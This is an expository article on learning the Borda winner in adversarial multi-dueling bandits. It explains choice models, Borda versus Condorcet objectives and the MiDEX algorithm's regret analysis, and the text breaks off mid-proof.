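# Learning the Borda winner from subset-wise comparisons: regret bounds and their limits

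## The problem: choosing a subset, seeing one winner, and paying for poor options

A multi-armed bandit problem is a model of repeated choice under uncertainty. In each round a learner, usually an algorithm, picks one of K options and sees a numerical reward for it. The learner tries to do nearly as well over time as if it had always picked the best option. The papers call an option an "arm" because the problem is named after a row of slot machines. The problem is hard because whenever the learner tries an unfamiliar option, it gives up a chance to pick the one that has looked best so far.

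Often nobody can supply the number. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys a variant for such cases, in which the learner chooses two options and sees only which one wins. In multi-dueling bandits, the learner chooses a subset of options and again sees a single winner. A person who reads four answers from a chatbot and clicks on the best gives this kind of feedback.

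### One round

Gajane (2024), in *Adversarial Multi-dueling Bandits*, sets the problem up as follows. Behind each round t stands a preference matrix $P_t$, a table with K rows and K columns. Its entry $P_t(i,j)$ is the chance that option i beats option j in a duel, meaning a comparison of exactly those two. The two chances for a pair add up to one, and an option placed against itself has an even chance:

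$$P_t(i,j) + P_t(j,i) = 1, \qquad P_t(i,i) = \tfrac12.$$

The learner never sees this table. What happens in the round is this:

1. The learner fills m slots, where m lies between 2 and K. It may choose at random, and it may put the same option into several slots.
2. One slot wins. Its chance of winning depends on $P_t$ through the pairwise-subset choice model, which amounts to a duel between two randomly chosen slots.
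3. The learner sees which slot won. It gets no ranking of the other slots and no hint of how close the result was.
4. The learner's regret grows by the amount by which the m slots, on average, fall short of the best option.

The regret in step 4 does not depend on which option won in step 3. Showing a weak option adds the same regret even if that option gets lucky and wins. The learner also cannot calculate its regret from the feedback, because an option's quality depends on how it fares against all the others, including those not shown. Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020), in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, identify this disconnect between feedback and regret as one of the main obstacles when preferences can change.

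Repeating an option matters because a learner that has settled on one can fill all m slots with it. That round adds no regret if the option is the best one, but it gives the learner no information, since the same option was bound to win.

### Scores and regret

"Quality" needs a definition, and the one Gajane uses is the Borda score, an option's average chance of winning a duel against each of the other options:

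$$b_t(i) = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \neq i} P_t(i,j).$$

Put differently, $b_t(i)$ is the chance that option i beats an opponent drawn at random from the other K − 1. The Borda winner is the option with the highest score. When preferences change from round to round, it is the option with the highest total:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} b_t(i),$$

where T, the horizon, is the total number of rounds. Let $a_{t,k}$ be the option in slot k of round t. Each slot falls short of the Borda winner by some amount, and regret averages these shortfalls over the slots and adds them up over the rounds:

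$$R_T = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \bigl( b_t(i^*) - b_t(a_{t,k}) \bigr).$$

Regret compares the learner with the best single option over all rounds, which need not be the best in any one round. Suppose three options score 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 in odd rounds and 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7 in even rounds. The second option never leads, but over an even number of rounds it has the highest total and is the Borda winner. A learner that showed the leader in each round would have negative regret. Low regret therefore means doing about as well as the best fixed option, which is a weaker result than matching the leader in every round.

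Gajane also chooses to average regret over the slots, so a poor option adds to the learner's regret even if nobody would ever pick it. For duels, Busa-Fekete and colleagues list two other measures, a "weak" regret that counts only the better of the two options shown and a "strong" regret that counts only the worse. Weak regret would suit a person who takes the winner and ignores the rest.

### Reading a regret bound

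Regret is random, because the winners are random and the learner may randomise too. Most of the results concern its expected value. (A second kind of guarantee, which Busa-Fekete and colleagues treat separately, holds with high probability, say in 99 runs out of 100.)

An upper bound such as $O((K \log K)^{1/3}\, T^{2/3})$, which Gajane states for his algorithm MiDEX, means that there is a constant $c$ such that expected regret is at most $c\,(K \log K)^{1/3}\, T^{2/3}$ for every sequence of preference matrices. Gajane's lower bound of $\Omega(K^{1/3}\, T^{2/3})$ means that for every learner there is some sequence of preferences on which its expected regret is at least a constant times $K^{1/3}\, T^{2/3}$. The learner's regret may still be much smaller on easier sequences. Some papers also write $\tilde O$, which drops logarithmic factors.

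Since scores lie between 0 and 1, regret can never exceed T, and a learner that keeps showing poor options has regret proportional to T. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round shrinks. When regret grows as T^(2/3), ignoring constants and K, it is 100 after a thousand rounds and 10,000 after a million, so the average per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01. If it grew as the square root of T, the usual worst-case rate for bandits with numerical rewards, it would be 1,000 after a million rounds.

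### Two kinds of winner

If every pair of options duels equally often, the Borda winner is the option with the highest expected number of wins. The Copeland winner is the option that beats the most others, where beating another option means having a chance above one half of winning a duel against it. The phrase "wins most pairwise contests" can therefore describe either winner, depending on whether a contest means a single duel or an overall match-up between two options. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues, 2015) defines an option's Copeland score as the number of others it beats in this sense, and describes the Borda winner as beating the others "by the most".

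A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option with a chance of at least one half. Some definitions require more than one half, but the difference matters only for exact ties. Barring ties, a Condorcet winner has the highest possible Copeland score. It can still have a mediocre Borda score, as A does when it beats B and C with chance 0.51 each and B beats C with chance 0.9.

| Option | Against A | Against B | Against C | Options it beats | Borda score |
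|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 2 | 0.510 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.695 |
| C | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.295 |

A is the Condorcet winner and B is the Borda winner. B's Borda score is (0.49 + 0.90)/2 = 0.695, and A's is (0.51 + 0.51)/2 = 0.51. With a hundred duels per pair, A would win 102 on average, B 139 and C 59.

The regret of a round follows from the last column. Showing all three options once gives a regret of 0.695 − 0.5 = 0.195. Filling every slot with B gives zero regret, and filling every slot with A gives 0.185. For the Condorcet objective, regret is usually the probability that the Condorcet winner beats the option shown, minus one half, averaged over the slots. By that measure, filling every slot with A gives zero regret, and filling every slot with B gives only 0.01. Settling on A when the designer wanted B therefore gives more than eighteen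 times as much regret per round as settling on B when the designer wanted A.

If C is removed, only the duel between A and B is left. A then scores 0.51 and B scores 0.49, so A becomes the Borda winner, even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. B had led only because it beat C by a wide margin, and a Borda score always depends in this way on which other options are in the set. Adding an exact copy of C to the original three would widen B's lead, raising its score to about 0.763 while A's stayed at 0.51.

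Whether this counts against Borda depends on what C is. In *Sparse Dueling Bandits*, Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues (2015) use a more extreme version of the example. One option beats each of the others with chance 0.51, while a second loses narrowly to the first and always beats the rest. They imagine the options as T-shirt designs and think it is clear that the second design should win. That is persuasive if all the designs are serious candidates and the aim is broad appeal. It is much less persuasive if most of them are designs nobody would print, because the second design's high score then comes mostly from beating those, and it lost to the first design in the only comparison that bears on the decision.

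### Why worst-case work uses Borda

The simplest reason to use the Borda winner is that one always exists, though it may be tied, because K scores always have a maximum. A Condorcet winner does not always exist. For example, suppose A beats B with probability 0.6, B beats C with probability 0.9, and C beats A with probability 0.6. Each option loses to another, so there is no Condorcet winner, and each beats exactly one, so all three tie on Copeland score. The Borda scores of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.65 and 0.35, so B is the Borda winner.

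Such cycles occur in data. Zoghi and colleagues took 136 ways of ranking web documents, used simulated clicks to estimate the chance that each would beat each of the others, and then drew 10,000 random subsets of every size. The share of subsets with a Condorcet winner fell rapidly as the subsets grew. This result depends on how the simulated users behave, since the full set of 136 had a Condorcet winner under two other standard click models. In the same sampled subsets, the Copeland and Borda winners overlapped only 51.49 per cent of the time, so the choice of objective often changes which option wins.

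The Condorcet assumption is much stronger when preferences change over time, because a learner measured against one fixed option needs that option to be a Condorcet winner in every round. Saha and colleagues object that this forces a supposedly arbitrary sequence to favour the same option throughout, which defeats the purpose of letting preferences change. Their motivating example is film recommendation, where tastes vary with the day and hour. If viewers prefer comedies to documentaries on Friday night and the reverse on Sunday morning, neither is a permanent Condorcet winner, but Borda scores can still be added up across the week. Saha and colleagues, and later Gajane, study a sequence of preference matrices that is arbitrary but fixed in advance, so it does not depend on what the learner does. The papers call this an "oblivious adversary".

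Copeland scores also always exist, but they suit this problem poorly. Moving one entry of the matrix from 0.4999 to 0.5001 changes an option's score by a whole match-up, and no fixed number of duels can reliably show which side of one half an entry is on if it may be arbitrarily close. Saha and colleagues point out that the Copeland winner is learnable only if one assumes a gap.

Jamieson and colleagues also argue that Borda is more robust to errors in estimating the matrix. In the table above, A is the Condorcet winner because its two entries are both 0.51. Distinguishing 0.51 from 0.5 at the usual 95 per cent level takes nearly ten thousand duels per entry. If the true value against C were 0.49, A would no longer be the Condorcet winner, but its Borda score would fall by only 0.01.

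### The case for Condorcet

There is still a good case for the Condorcet winner. In a direct comparison, people would choose it over the Borda winner more often than not. Zoghi and colleagues consider this "good reason to insist on selecting it" whenever it exists. It also remains the winner if C or any other rival is removed, whereas the Borda winner can change.

Assuming a permanent Condorcet winner also has a practical benefit. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (Akash, Gajane and Singh, 2026) makes this assumption and obtains worst-case regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$, measured against that winner. With ten options and a million rounds, ignoring constants, $\sqrt{KT}$ is about 3,200, while the Borda rate, $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, is about 21,500. Only the growth rates can be compared, because the two kinds of regret measure different things, as the example with A and B showed. The assumption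 is also less restrictive than the objection suggests, since the winner's margins may vary between zero and one half from round to round, and preferences among the other options may change without limit. When one option is consistently a little better than the rest and only the strength of preference varies, a Condorcet winner seems a reasonable benchmark, and using Borda instead gives a larger regret bound in exchange for unneeded generality.

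### When the two agree

The choice stops mattering if preferences are orderly enough. Strong stochastic transitivity is the condition that whenever i beats or ties j, and j beats or ties k, then i does at least as well against k as the better of those two results:

$$P(i,j) \ge \tfrac12 \ \text{ and } \ P(j,k) \ge \tfrac12 \quad \Longrightarrow \quad P(i,k) \ge \max\{P(i,j),\, P(j,k)\}.$$

Akash and colleagues prove that under this condition a Condorcet winner is also a Borda winner. They compare how the Condorcet winner a and any other option i do against a third option j.

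- If i beats or ties j, then a beats or ties i, which beats or ties j, and the condition gives $P(a,j) \ge P(i,j)$.
- If i loses to j, then $P(i,j) < \tfrac12 \le P(a,j)$, simply because a is the Condorcet winner.

So $a$ does at least as well as $i$ against every third option, and also in their own duel, since $P(a,i) \ge \tfrac12 \ge P(i,a)$. Averaging gives $b(a) \ge b(i)$. If the same option is the Condorcet winner in every round and every round's matrix meets the condition, the inequality holds in each round and therefore for the totals.

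The example of A, B and C breaks the condition in one place. A beats B, and B beats C with chance 0.9, so A would have to beat C with chance at least 0.9, but the chance is only 0.51. The preferences still contain no cycle, since A beats both B and C, and B beats C. They therefore satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, which *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (2026) describes as a standard sufficient condition for an underlying order with a Condorcet winner at the top. A consistent ranking is thus not enough to make the two objectives agree, because agreement also depends on the margins.

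They do agree in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, where each option has a fixed positive strength w and i beats j with chance $w_i/(w_i + w_j)$, so a stronger option does better against every opponent. Real preferences may not fit this model. Jamieson and colleagues say that the transitivity conditions that early dueling algorithms relied on "are often violated in practice".

### Where the problem came from

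Yue and Joachims introduced dueling bandits in 2009, with search engines in mind, and most of the work that followed assumed fixed preferences and a Condorcet winner. Brost and colleagues extended the comparison to more than two options in 2016, but let the learner see the outcomes of pairwise comparisons within the subset. In 2018, Saha and Gopalan limited the feedback to the winner and introduced the pairwise-subset choice model. Separately, a 2015 paper by Gajane, Urvoy and Clérot allowed preferences to change in duels, but gave every option a numerical utility in each round and, as Saha and colleagues describe it, let the learner see the difference in utility as well as the winner. In 2020, Saha, Koren and Mansour removed the utilities, allowing arbitrary preference matrices, and limited the feedback to a win or a loss. In 2024, Gajane combined their worst-case preferences and Borda objective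 with Saha and Gopalan's choice model.

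## How a winner is drawn from a subset, and why larger subsets need not tell more

A preference matrix gives only the probabilities of winning duels. If a learner shows four options at once, another rule must set how often each one wins. The papers call such a rule a subset choice model. Gajane uses the pairwise-subset choice model, which Saha and Gopalan introduced in *Battle of Bandits* (2018). The choice of model largely determines whether a learner gains anything by showing more than two options.

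### A duel between two random slots

Let A(i) be the option in slot i. Under the pairwise-subset model, slot i wins with chance

$$W(i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{2\,P(A(i), A(j))}{m(m-1)}.$$

There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs of slots, so a random draw picks any given pair with probability 2/(m(m − 1)). The formula therefore describes drawing two slots at random, holding a duel between them, and declaring its winner the winner of the whole subset. Once the pair is drawn, the other m − 2 slots have no effect on the result. The slots' chances of winning add up to one because every pair has exactly one winner.

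The same formula can be split into two factors:

$$W(i) = \frac{2}{m} \times \frac{1}{m-1} \sum_{j \neq i} P(A(i), A(j)).$$

The first factor is the chance that the draw picks slot i, and the second is the chance that slot i then wins. The second factor is a Borda score computed over the subset instead of all K options. If the learner shows every option exactly once, W(i) equals 2/K times the option's full Borda score, so the option most likely to win is the Borda winner. In the earlier example, A narrowly beats B and C, and B beats C with chance 0.9. When all three appear together, A wins 34 per cent of the time, B 46.3 per cent and C 19.7 per cent.

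This makes the model convenient for the Borda objective. It also works with any preference matrix, including one with cycles, as a theory of worst-case preferences requires.

### The ceiling on winning

A slot can win only if it is drawn, which happens with probability 2/m, so an option that fills a single slot cannot win more often than that, however good it is. With four different options, one that always beats each of the others wins only half the rounds, and the other half go to options it would always beat. With ten different options, it wins only a fifth of the rounds.

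The ceiling gives a simple test of the model, even when preferences change, because it holds in every round for every preference matrix. Suppose people compare the same four answers in 100 rounds, and one answer, named in advance, wins 65 times. Under the model, the chance of 65 or more wins is at most about 0.2 per cent. If somebody instead picks the answer afterwards because it won most often, the chance is at most about 0.7 per cent, since any of the four could have been picked.

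The model also sets a minimum on how often weak options win. With four slots, the draw picks any two particular slots with chance 1/6, and one of the two then has to win. Two poor answers in a subset of four must therefore win at least a sixth of the rounds between them. Under the model, the chance that neither wins in 50 rounds is at most about one in 9,000. A person who reads all four answers and reliably picks the best will break one of these limits whenever one answer is clearly better than the rest or two are clearly worse. Data that stay within the limits do not confirm the model, since many other models would also fit them.

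### Simulating a subset with duels

Because the model reduces a subset to a duel, a learner that can only hold duels can run any algorithm designed for subsets:

1. The subset algorithm fills its m slots as usual.
2. A wrapper program draws two different slots at random.
3. The wrapper holds a real duel between the options in those slots.
4. It passes the winning slot back to the subset algorithm as the winner of the whole subset.

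The subset algorithm receives each winner with exactly its probability under the model, so it behaves as it would with a real comparison of all m options. Saha and Gopalan proposed this reduction for fixed preferences, and Gajane proved that it also preserves expected regret for an arbitrary sequence of preference matrices. In the proof, each slot enters the duel with probability 2/m and accounts for half of the duel's regret, so its weight is 1/m, as in the regret of the full subset.

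In the example with A, B and C, showing all three gives a regret of 0.195. The duels A–B, A–C and B–C have regrets of 0.0925, 0.2925 and 0.2, which also average 0.195. The regret of a single duel varies, so the two methods agree only in expectation.

No subset algorithm can therefore have a lower worst-case expected regret than the best dueling algorithm, because the wrapper would turn it into a better dueling algorithm. This means any lower bound for duels also applies to subsets, and Gajane's lower bound comes from this argument. The learner in fact gets less information from a subset than from a duel. After a duel it knows which option lost, but after a comparison of ten options it does not know which of the other nine the winner beat.

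For fixed preferences with a Condorcet winner, Saha and Gopalan prove a lower bound on regret of order K log T, which their Battling-Duel algorithm matches. The bound does not fall as the subsets grow. They describe this as perhaps surprising, but it is less so given the simulation, because the model assumes that only two of the options compete. Testing whether larger subsets help in general requires a model in which all the options compete.

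### Models in which every option competes

In the Plackett-Luce model, each option has a fixed positive weight w and wins a subset S in proportion to it:

$$\Pr(i \mid S) = \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j \in S} w_j}.$$

With two options this is the Bradley-Terry-Luce model from the previous section. Some papers call the general version the multinomial logit model.

Plackett-Luce is a random utility model, a type of model in which each option $i$ has a fixed utility $\theta_i$. In every round, random noise is added to the utility of each option shown, and the option with the highest total wins. In the simplest versions, the noise is independent and identically distributed across options. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly Plackett-Luce with $w_i = e^{\theta_i}$. Gaussian noise gives the probit model, in which the winning probabilities have no simple formula and require numerical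 integration.

These models can agree on every duel and still disagree about subsets. Suppose A beats each of B, C and D with chance 0.9, and those three are evenly matched. Under Plackett-Luce the weights are then 9, 1, 1 and 1. Showing all four together gives these chances:

| Model | A wins | B wins (same for C and D) | A's wins for each win by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise-subset | 45.0% | 18.3% | 2.5 |
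| Plackett-Luce | 75.0% | 8.3% | 9.0 |
| Random utility, Gaussian noise | 78.2% | 7.3% | 10.7 |

The Gaussian and Plackett-Luce results are close, while the pairwise-subset model gives A far fewer wins. A learner could not predict which row to expect even if it had the exact probability of every duel.

The last column shows a property of Plackett-Luce called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In a duel, A wins nine times for each win by B, and the ratio stays at nine whatever other items are in the subset. Saha and Gopalan (2020) note in *Best-item Learning in Random Utility Models with Subset Choices* that Plackett-Luce is the only random utility model with independent noise that has this property.

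This lets a learner estimate how A would do against B in a duel by taking all the rounds that either of them won and counting the share that went to A. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, prove that with v such rounds, the estimate is too high by η or more with probability at most $e^{-2v\eta^2}$, and the same bound holds for being too low. This is the standard guarantee for v real duels, and it holds even if the learner chooses its subsets based on earlier results. In the pairwise-subset row, the same count would put A's chance against B at 71 per cent instead of 90.

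Plackett-Luce is also restrictive because it describes each option by one number, which rules out cycles and any disagreement between the Condorcet and Borda winners. The results that follow assume fixed preferences. They are relevant to the value of larger subsets, but they do not establish how fast regret grows when preferences can change arbitrarily.

### How much one winner is worth

Under Plackett-Luce all m options compete, so it would be natural to expect a winner from a large subset to reveal more than the winner of a duel. *PAC Battling Bandits* shows that in the hardest cases it hardly does. The task there is to find a near-best option, meaning one that beats the best with chance above ½ − ε, and to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ. With winner feedback, any algorithm needs a number of rounds of order

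$$\frac{K}{\epsilon^2} \ln \frac{1}{\delta}$$

on some set of weights, and the subset size does not appear.

One of the paper's algorithms, Divide-and-Battle, shows why m cancels out of the main term in the number of rounds. It splits the K options into K/m groups, shows each group repeatedly, keeps the most frequent winner of each and repeats the process with the survivors. In a group of nearly equal options, each wins only about one round in m, so a reliable choice takes about m/ε² rounds per group, ignoring logarithms. Larger groups need proportionately more rounds, but there are proportionately fewer of them, so the first pass takes about K/ε² rounds for any m. Later passes add only a constant factor. The algorithm's bound still depends on m logarithmically, because it contains ln(m/δ) instead of ln(1/δ). A second algorithm, Halving-Battle, avoids that dependence if the learner may also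 show subsets smaller than m.

Results of this kind ignore constants, so larger subsets may still give a modest gain. To calculate its size, suppose four options are equally strong and A's weight then rises by a small fraction ε. The number of rounds needed to notice the change is proportional to p(1 − p)/s², where p is A's chance of winning and s is how much that chance rises.

- In a Plackett-Luce comparison of all four, p is 1/4 and s is 3ε/16, which gives 3ε²/16.
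- In a duel that includes A, p is 1/2 and s is ε/4, which gives ε²/4. A random duel among the four includes A only half the time, so the average is ε²/8.

One comparison of four options is therefore worth one and a half random duels among them. For a subset of m nearly equal options the factor is 2(1 − 1/m), so no subset is ever worth two duels. The same calculation for other models gives quite different results:

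| Model | One winner from 4 options, in duels | One winner from 10 options, in duels |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise-subset | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Plackett-Luce (Gumbel noise) | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Random utility, Gaussian noise | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| Random utility, uniform noise | 2.7 | 13.9 |

The difference comes from how often chance decides the winner in a large subset. Gumbel noise sometimes produces very high values, and among many options one is likely to get such a value and win regardless of its quality. Uniform noise has a hard upper limit, and the winning total in a large subset is always close to it, so a small advantage in utility often decides the winner. Gaussian noise lies in between, and larger subsets give more information, but the amount grows slowly with size.

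In *Best-item Learning*, Saha and Gopalan prove that, for random utility models with six kinds of noise, including Gumbel, Gaussian and uniform, an algorithm similar to Divide-and-Battle finds a near-best option in a number of rounds of order (K/ε²) ln(m/δ). Their proof needs only that a better option keeps some minimum advantage over a worse one in every subset that contains both, not the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This upper bound shows that larger subsets do little harm. The lower bound, which rules out any substantial gain, uses a family of Plackett-Luce models. Saha and Gopalan suggest that the benefit of testing more options and the difficulty of winning against more rivals "roughly balance each other out". That is right for Gumbel noise, but the table shows that the benefit is larger with Gaussian or uniform noise.

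All these figures count rounds, regardless of how long a round takes. Comparing ten answers requires reading five times as many as a duel does, but under Plackett-Luce the result is worth at most 1.8 duels. If reading time matters most, duels are the better choice under that model.

### Regret and the easy cases

Finding a good option quickly is a different aim from keeping regret low along the way, because regret also depends on what the learner shows while it searches. Saha and Gopalan (2019), in *Combinatorial Bandits with Relative Feedback*, study regret under Plackett-Luce. The learner may show any number of different options up to m, and its regret in a round is the average shortfall in weight. They prove that for any reasonable algorithm with winner feedback, expected regret eventually reaches at least

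$$(K-1)\, \frac{w_1}{w_1/w_2 - 1}\, \ln T,$$

where $w_1$ is the highest weight and $w_2$ the second highest. Once again m does not appear.

The theorem is stated for every set of weights, which is too strong. The proof sketch uses a case where all options but the best are equally good, and the bound makes sense there. If there is one close rival and the rest are much worse, the learner can rule out the rest quickly, so each of them should add less regret than the close rival does. The safe conclusion is that in some hard cases, larger subsets do not improve the rate.

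The paper's algorithm, MaxMin-UCB, achieves the optimal regret order of K ln T with winner feedback without showing more than two options at a time. It compares promising options in pairs and shows a single option once there is enough evidence that it is the best. A learner can therefore reach the optimal order without larger subsets, even if it is allowed to show forty options at once.

Larger subsets can help when the problem is easy. Saha and Gopalan (2019), in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model*, consider how long it takes to identify the single best option. With the highest weight set to 1, their bound on the number of rounds is, apart from logarithmic factors, of order

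$$\frac{\Theta_m}{m} \sum_{i=2}^{K} \max\left(1, \frac{1}{\Delta_i^2}\right),$$

where $\Theta_m$ is the sum of the m highest weights and $\Delta_i$ is the difference in weight between the best option and option i. Suppose the best option has weight 1 and all the others 0.01. Going from duels to subsets of ten reduces $\Theta_m/m$ from 0.505 to 0.109, a saving of about 78 per cent. If the others instead have weight 0.99, it falls only from 0.995 to 0.991, so there is almost no saving.

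Larger subsets help in the easy case because a dominant option wins nearly every round, and each win counts against all its rivals at once. This help matters least there, because even with duels, a gap of 0.99 makes the problem thousands of times easier than a gap of 0.01.

The formula also predicts that larger subsets reduce the number of rounds needed in a case where they cannot. Suppose the best option has one close rival and all the others have weights near zero. $\Theta_m$ is then about 2, so for large m the formula divides the number of rounds needed to separate the two leaders by roughly m/2. But each round gives at most one observation about which of the two is better, so separating them takes on the order of 1/Δ² rounds, where Δ is the difference between their weights, however many of the other options are in the subset. The reduction is credible when one option's weight is far above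 all the rest, as in the paper's example.

### Rankings and pairwise results

A learner gains much more from seeing the top r options of each subset in order. Under Plackett-Luce, such a ranking is equivalent to drawing a winner, removing it, and drawing again from the rest until r options have been drawn. *PAC Battling Bandits* shows that the lower bound on the number of rounds falls by a factor of r, and its algorithms achieve this reduction up to logarithmic factors. *Combinatorial Bandits* finds the same improvement for regret, which falls from order K ln T to order (K/r) ln T. *Best-item Learning* extends the improvement in the number of rounds to random utility models with other kinds of noise.

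The algorithms break rankings into pairwise results. Ranking the top three of ten options gives 24 results, three among the top three and 21 between them and the seven unranked options. Picking only a winner from ten gives nine. These counts overstate the information because results from the same round are not independent. Under Plackett-Luce, when the options are nearly equal, the nine results from one winner carry at most as much information as 1.8 duels.

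In simulations with 50 options and subsets of up to 40, Saha and Gopalan found that MaxMin-UCB's regret fell as the rankings grew longer. They generated the data from Plackett-Luce models, so the simulations test the algorithm but not whether people choose as those models assume.

Some earlier work gives the learner pairwise results directly. In *Multi-Dueling Bandits and Their Application to Online Ranker Evaluation*, by Brost, Seldin and colleagues (2016), the learner sees the outcomes of some of the m(m − 1)/2 possible duels within the subset, as Gajane describes it. Four options give six possible duels and ten give 45, so a larger subset can provide far more information in a single round. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Dueling Bandits*, work with feedback of this kind and say that an effective algorithm's regret should improve as m increases. Under winner feedback and the pairwise-subset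 model, the simulation by duels shows that worst-case regret cannot improve with m.

### Choice bandits

*Choice Bandits*, by Agarwal, Johnson and Agarwal, assumes less about how people choose from a subset. The learner shows at most a fixed number of options and sees a single choice, drawn from an underlying multi-option choice model. The benchmark is the generalized Condorcet winner, which Gajane describes as an option with the greatest chance of winning in every subset that contains it.

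Under Plackett-Luce, the option with the highest weight always meets this condition, as does the option with the highest utility in a random utility model with independent, identically distributed noise. Under the pairwise-subset model, there may be no such option, even when an ordinary Condorcet winner exists. In the example with A, B and C, A is more likely to win a duel with B, but B is the most likely winner when all three appear together, by 46.3 per cent to 34 per cent. C is not the most likely winner of any subset, so no option meets the condition.

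## The MiDEX algorithm and its worst-case guarantee

Gajane designed the MiDEX algorithm for worst-case preferences and winner feedback. Under the pairwise-subset model, a duel between two random slots decides each round, and the learner does not see which two. MiDEX reduces this uncertainty by filling all m slots with copies of only two options. The resulting problem is very close to ordinary duels, so MiDEX uses Dueling-EXP3, an earlier algorithm by Saha and colleagues for ordinary duels, with one correction.

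### The two-option algorithm

Dueling-EXP3 keeps a probability $q_t(i)$ for every option, starting at 1/K each. A round has four steps:

1. The learner draws two options, x and y, independently from these probabilities. It may draw the same option twice.
2. It holds a duel and records o = 1 if x wins and o = 0 if y wins.
3. It gives x an estimated score of $o/(K\,q_t(x)\,q_t(y))$ and every other option an estimate of 0.
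4. It adds the estimates to running totals and computes new probabilities from the totals.

The division in step 3 makes up for uneven sampling. If the learner rarely draws an option, most of that option's estimates are 0, so the few that are not have to be large. The learner draws i as x and j as y with probability $q_t(i)\,q_t(j)$, which cancels the same product in the denominator:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat s_t(i)] = \sum_{j=1}^{K} q_t(i)\,q_t(j)\,\frac{P_t(i,j)}{K\,q_t(i)\,q_t(j)} = \frac1K \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_t(i,j) = s_t(i).$$

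The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning correct on average. Here $s_t(i)$ is the shifted Borda score, which differs from the Borda score $b_t(i)$ only in that an option may also face itself, with an even chance of winning. The two are related by $s_t(i) = \frac{K-1}{K} b_t(i) + \frac{1}{2K}$, so they rank the options identically, and regret in Borda scores is K/(K − 1) times regret in shifted scores. The K shifted scores average exactly one half in every round, because the two options' chances of winning in each pair add up to one.

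Step 4 uses exponential weights. Each option's weight is e raised to η times its total, where η is a small learning rate, and $\tilde q_{t+1}(i)$ is its share of all the weight. The learner then mixes in some uniform exploration:

$$q_{t+1}(i) = (1-\gamma)\,\tilde q_{t+1}(i) + \frac{\gamma}{K}.$$

This guarantees every option a probability of at least γ/K, which keeps the divisor in step 3 from getting too close to zero. With suitable η and γ, Saha and colleagues prove that expected regret is at most $6\,(K \log K)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$ for any preferences fixed in advance, where log is the natural logarithm.

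### From two slots to m

MiDEX draws x and y in the same way, then fills half the slots with copies of x and the other half with copies of y. If m is odd, a coin toss decides which option gets the extra slot. The learner sees the winning slot and sets o = 1 if it holds x.

This outcome understates the difference between the two options, because some hidden duels are between two copies of the same option. With m = 4, the slots hold x, x, y and y. Of the six possible pairs, one is x against x, one is y against y, and four are x against y. The chance that x wins is therefore

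$$\frac16 + \frac23\,P_t(x,y).$$

If x beats y with chance 0.9, x wins the subset only 76.7 per cent of the time. MiDEX corrects for this by subtracting 1/6 from o and dividing by 2/3, so a win for x counts as 1.25 and a loss as −0.25. The average is then 0.767 × 1.25 − 0.233 × 0.25 = 0.9, the chance that x beats y.

For general m, let $\beta_m$ be the chance that the hidden duel is between x and y. It equals m/(2(m − 1)) for even m and (m + 1)/(2m) for odd m. In the remaining rounds, copies of one option meet each other, and x and y are equally likely to be that option. The corrected outcome is

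$$g = \frac{o - (1-\beta_m)/2}{\beta_m},$$

and its mean is $P_t(x,y)$. The estimate for x becomes $g/(K\,q_t(x)\,q_t(y))$, and everything else is as in Dueling-EXP3. With m = 2, $\beta_m$ is 1 and the correction disappears.

In the first round with ten options, four slots and a horizon of a million rounds, every option has probability 0.1. If the learner draws option 3 as x and option 7 as y, the divisor is 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1, so option 3 gets an estimate of 12.5 if it wins and −2.5 if it loses. Its true score is between 0 and 1, so a single estimate is noisy and the learning rate has to be small. Gajane's formulas give η ≈ 0.000068 and γ ≈ 0.032, so a win raises option 3's weight by about 0.085 per cent and a loss lowers it by about 0.017 per cent.

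Once one option has nearly all the weight, the learner draws this leader with probability 0.971 and each other option with probability 0.0032. In about 94 per cent of rounds it draws the leader twice and learns nothing. A given pair of other options comes up in a given order only once in about 98,000 rounds, but if x wins such a round, its estimate is about 12,300 and its weight more than doubles. These estimates are correct on average but vary enormously, and this variation makes regret grow as the two-thirds power of T.

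### Why the estimates are so noisy

The proof measures noise by the second moment, the expected square of the estimates weighted by the learner's probabilities. Let G be an upper bound on the size of the corrected outcome. Gajane uses G = (3m + 1)/(2m + 2), which is always below 3/2. Squaring the estimate puts $q_t(i)^2\,q_t(j)^2$ in the denominator, and the chance of the draw cancels only one factor of each:

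$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_i q_t(i)\,\hat s_t(i)^2\Bigr] \le \frac{G^2}{K^2} \sum_i \sum_j \frac{q_t(i)\cdot q_t(i)\,q_t(j)}{q_t(i)^2\,q_t(j)^2} = \frac{G^2}{K} \sum_j \frac{1}{q_t(j)} \le \frac{G^2 K}{\gamma}.$$

The weighting cancels the remaining factor of $q_t(i)$ but not the opponent's factor, $1/q_t(j)$. Every probability is at least γ/K, so each of the K terms in the last sum is at most K/γ.

A bandit problem with numerical rewards has no opponent, so the learner divides by only one probability. The same calculation then gives a second moment of at most K, with no dependence on γ. The extra factor of 1/γ arises because a Borda score depends on results against all the options, including poor ones that the learner would otherwise avoid showing.

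### Balancing three costs

The rest of the proof relates these estimates to regret. Let $W_t$ be the sum of all the weights before round t. It starts at K and ends no lower than the final weight of the Borda winner i*. From one round to the next, it grows by the factor

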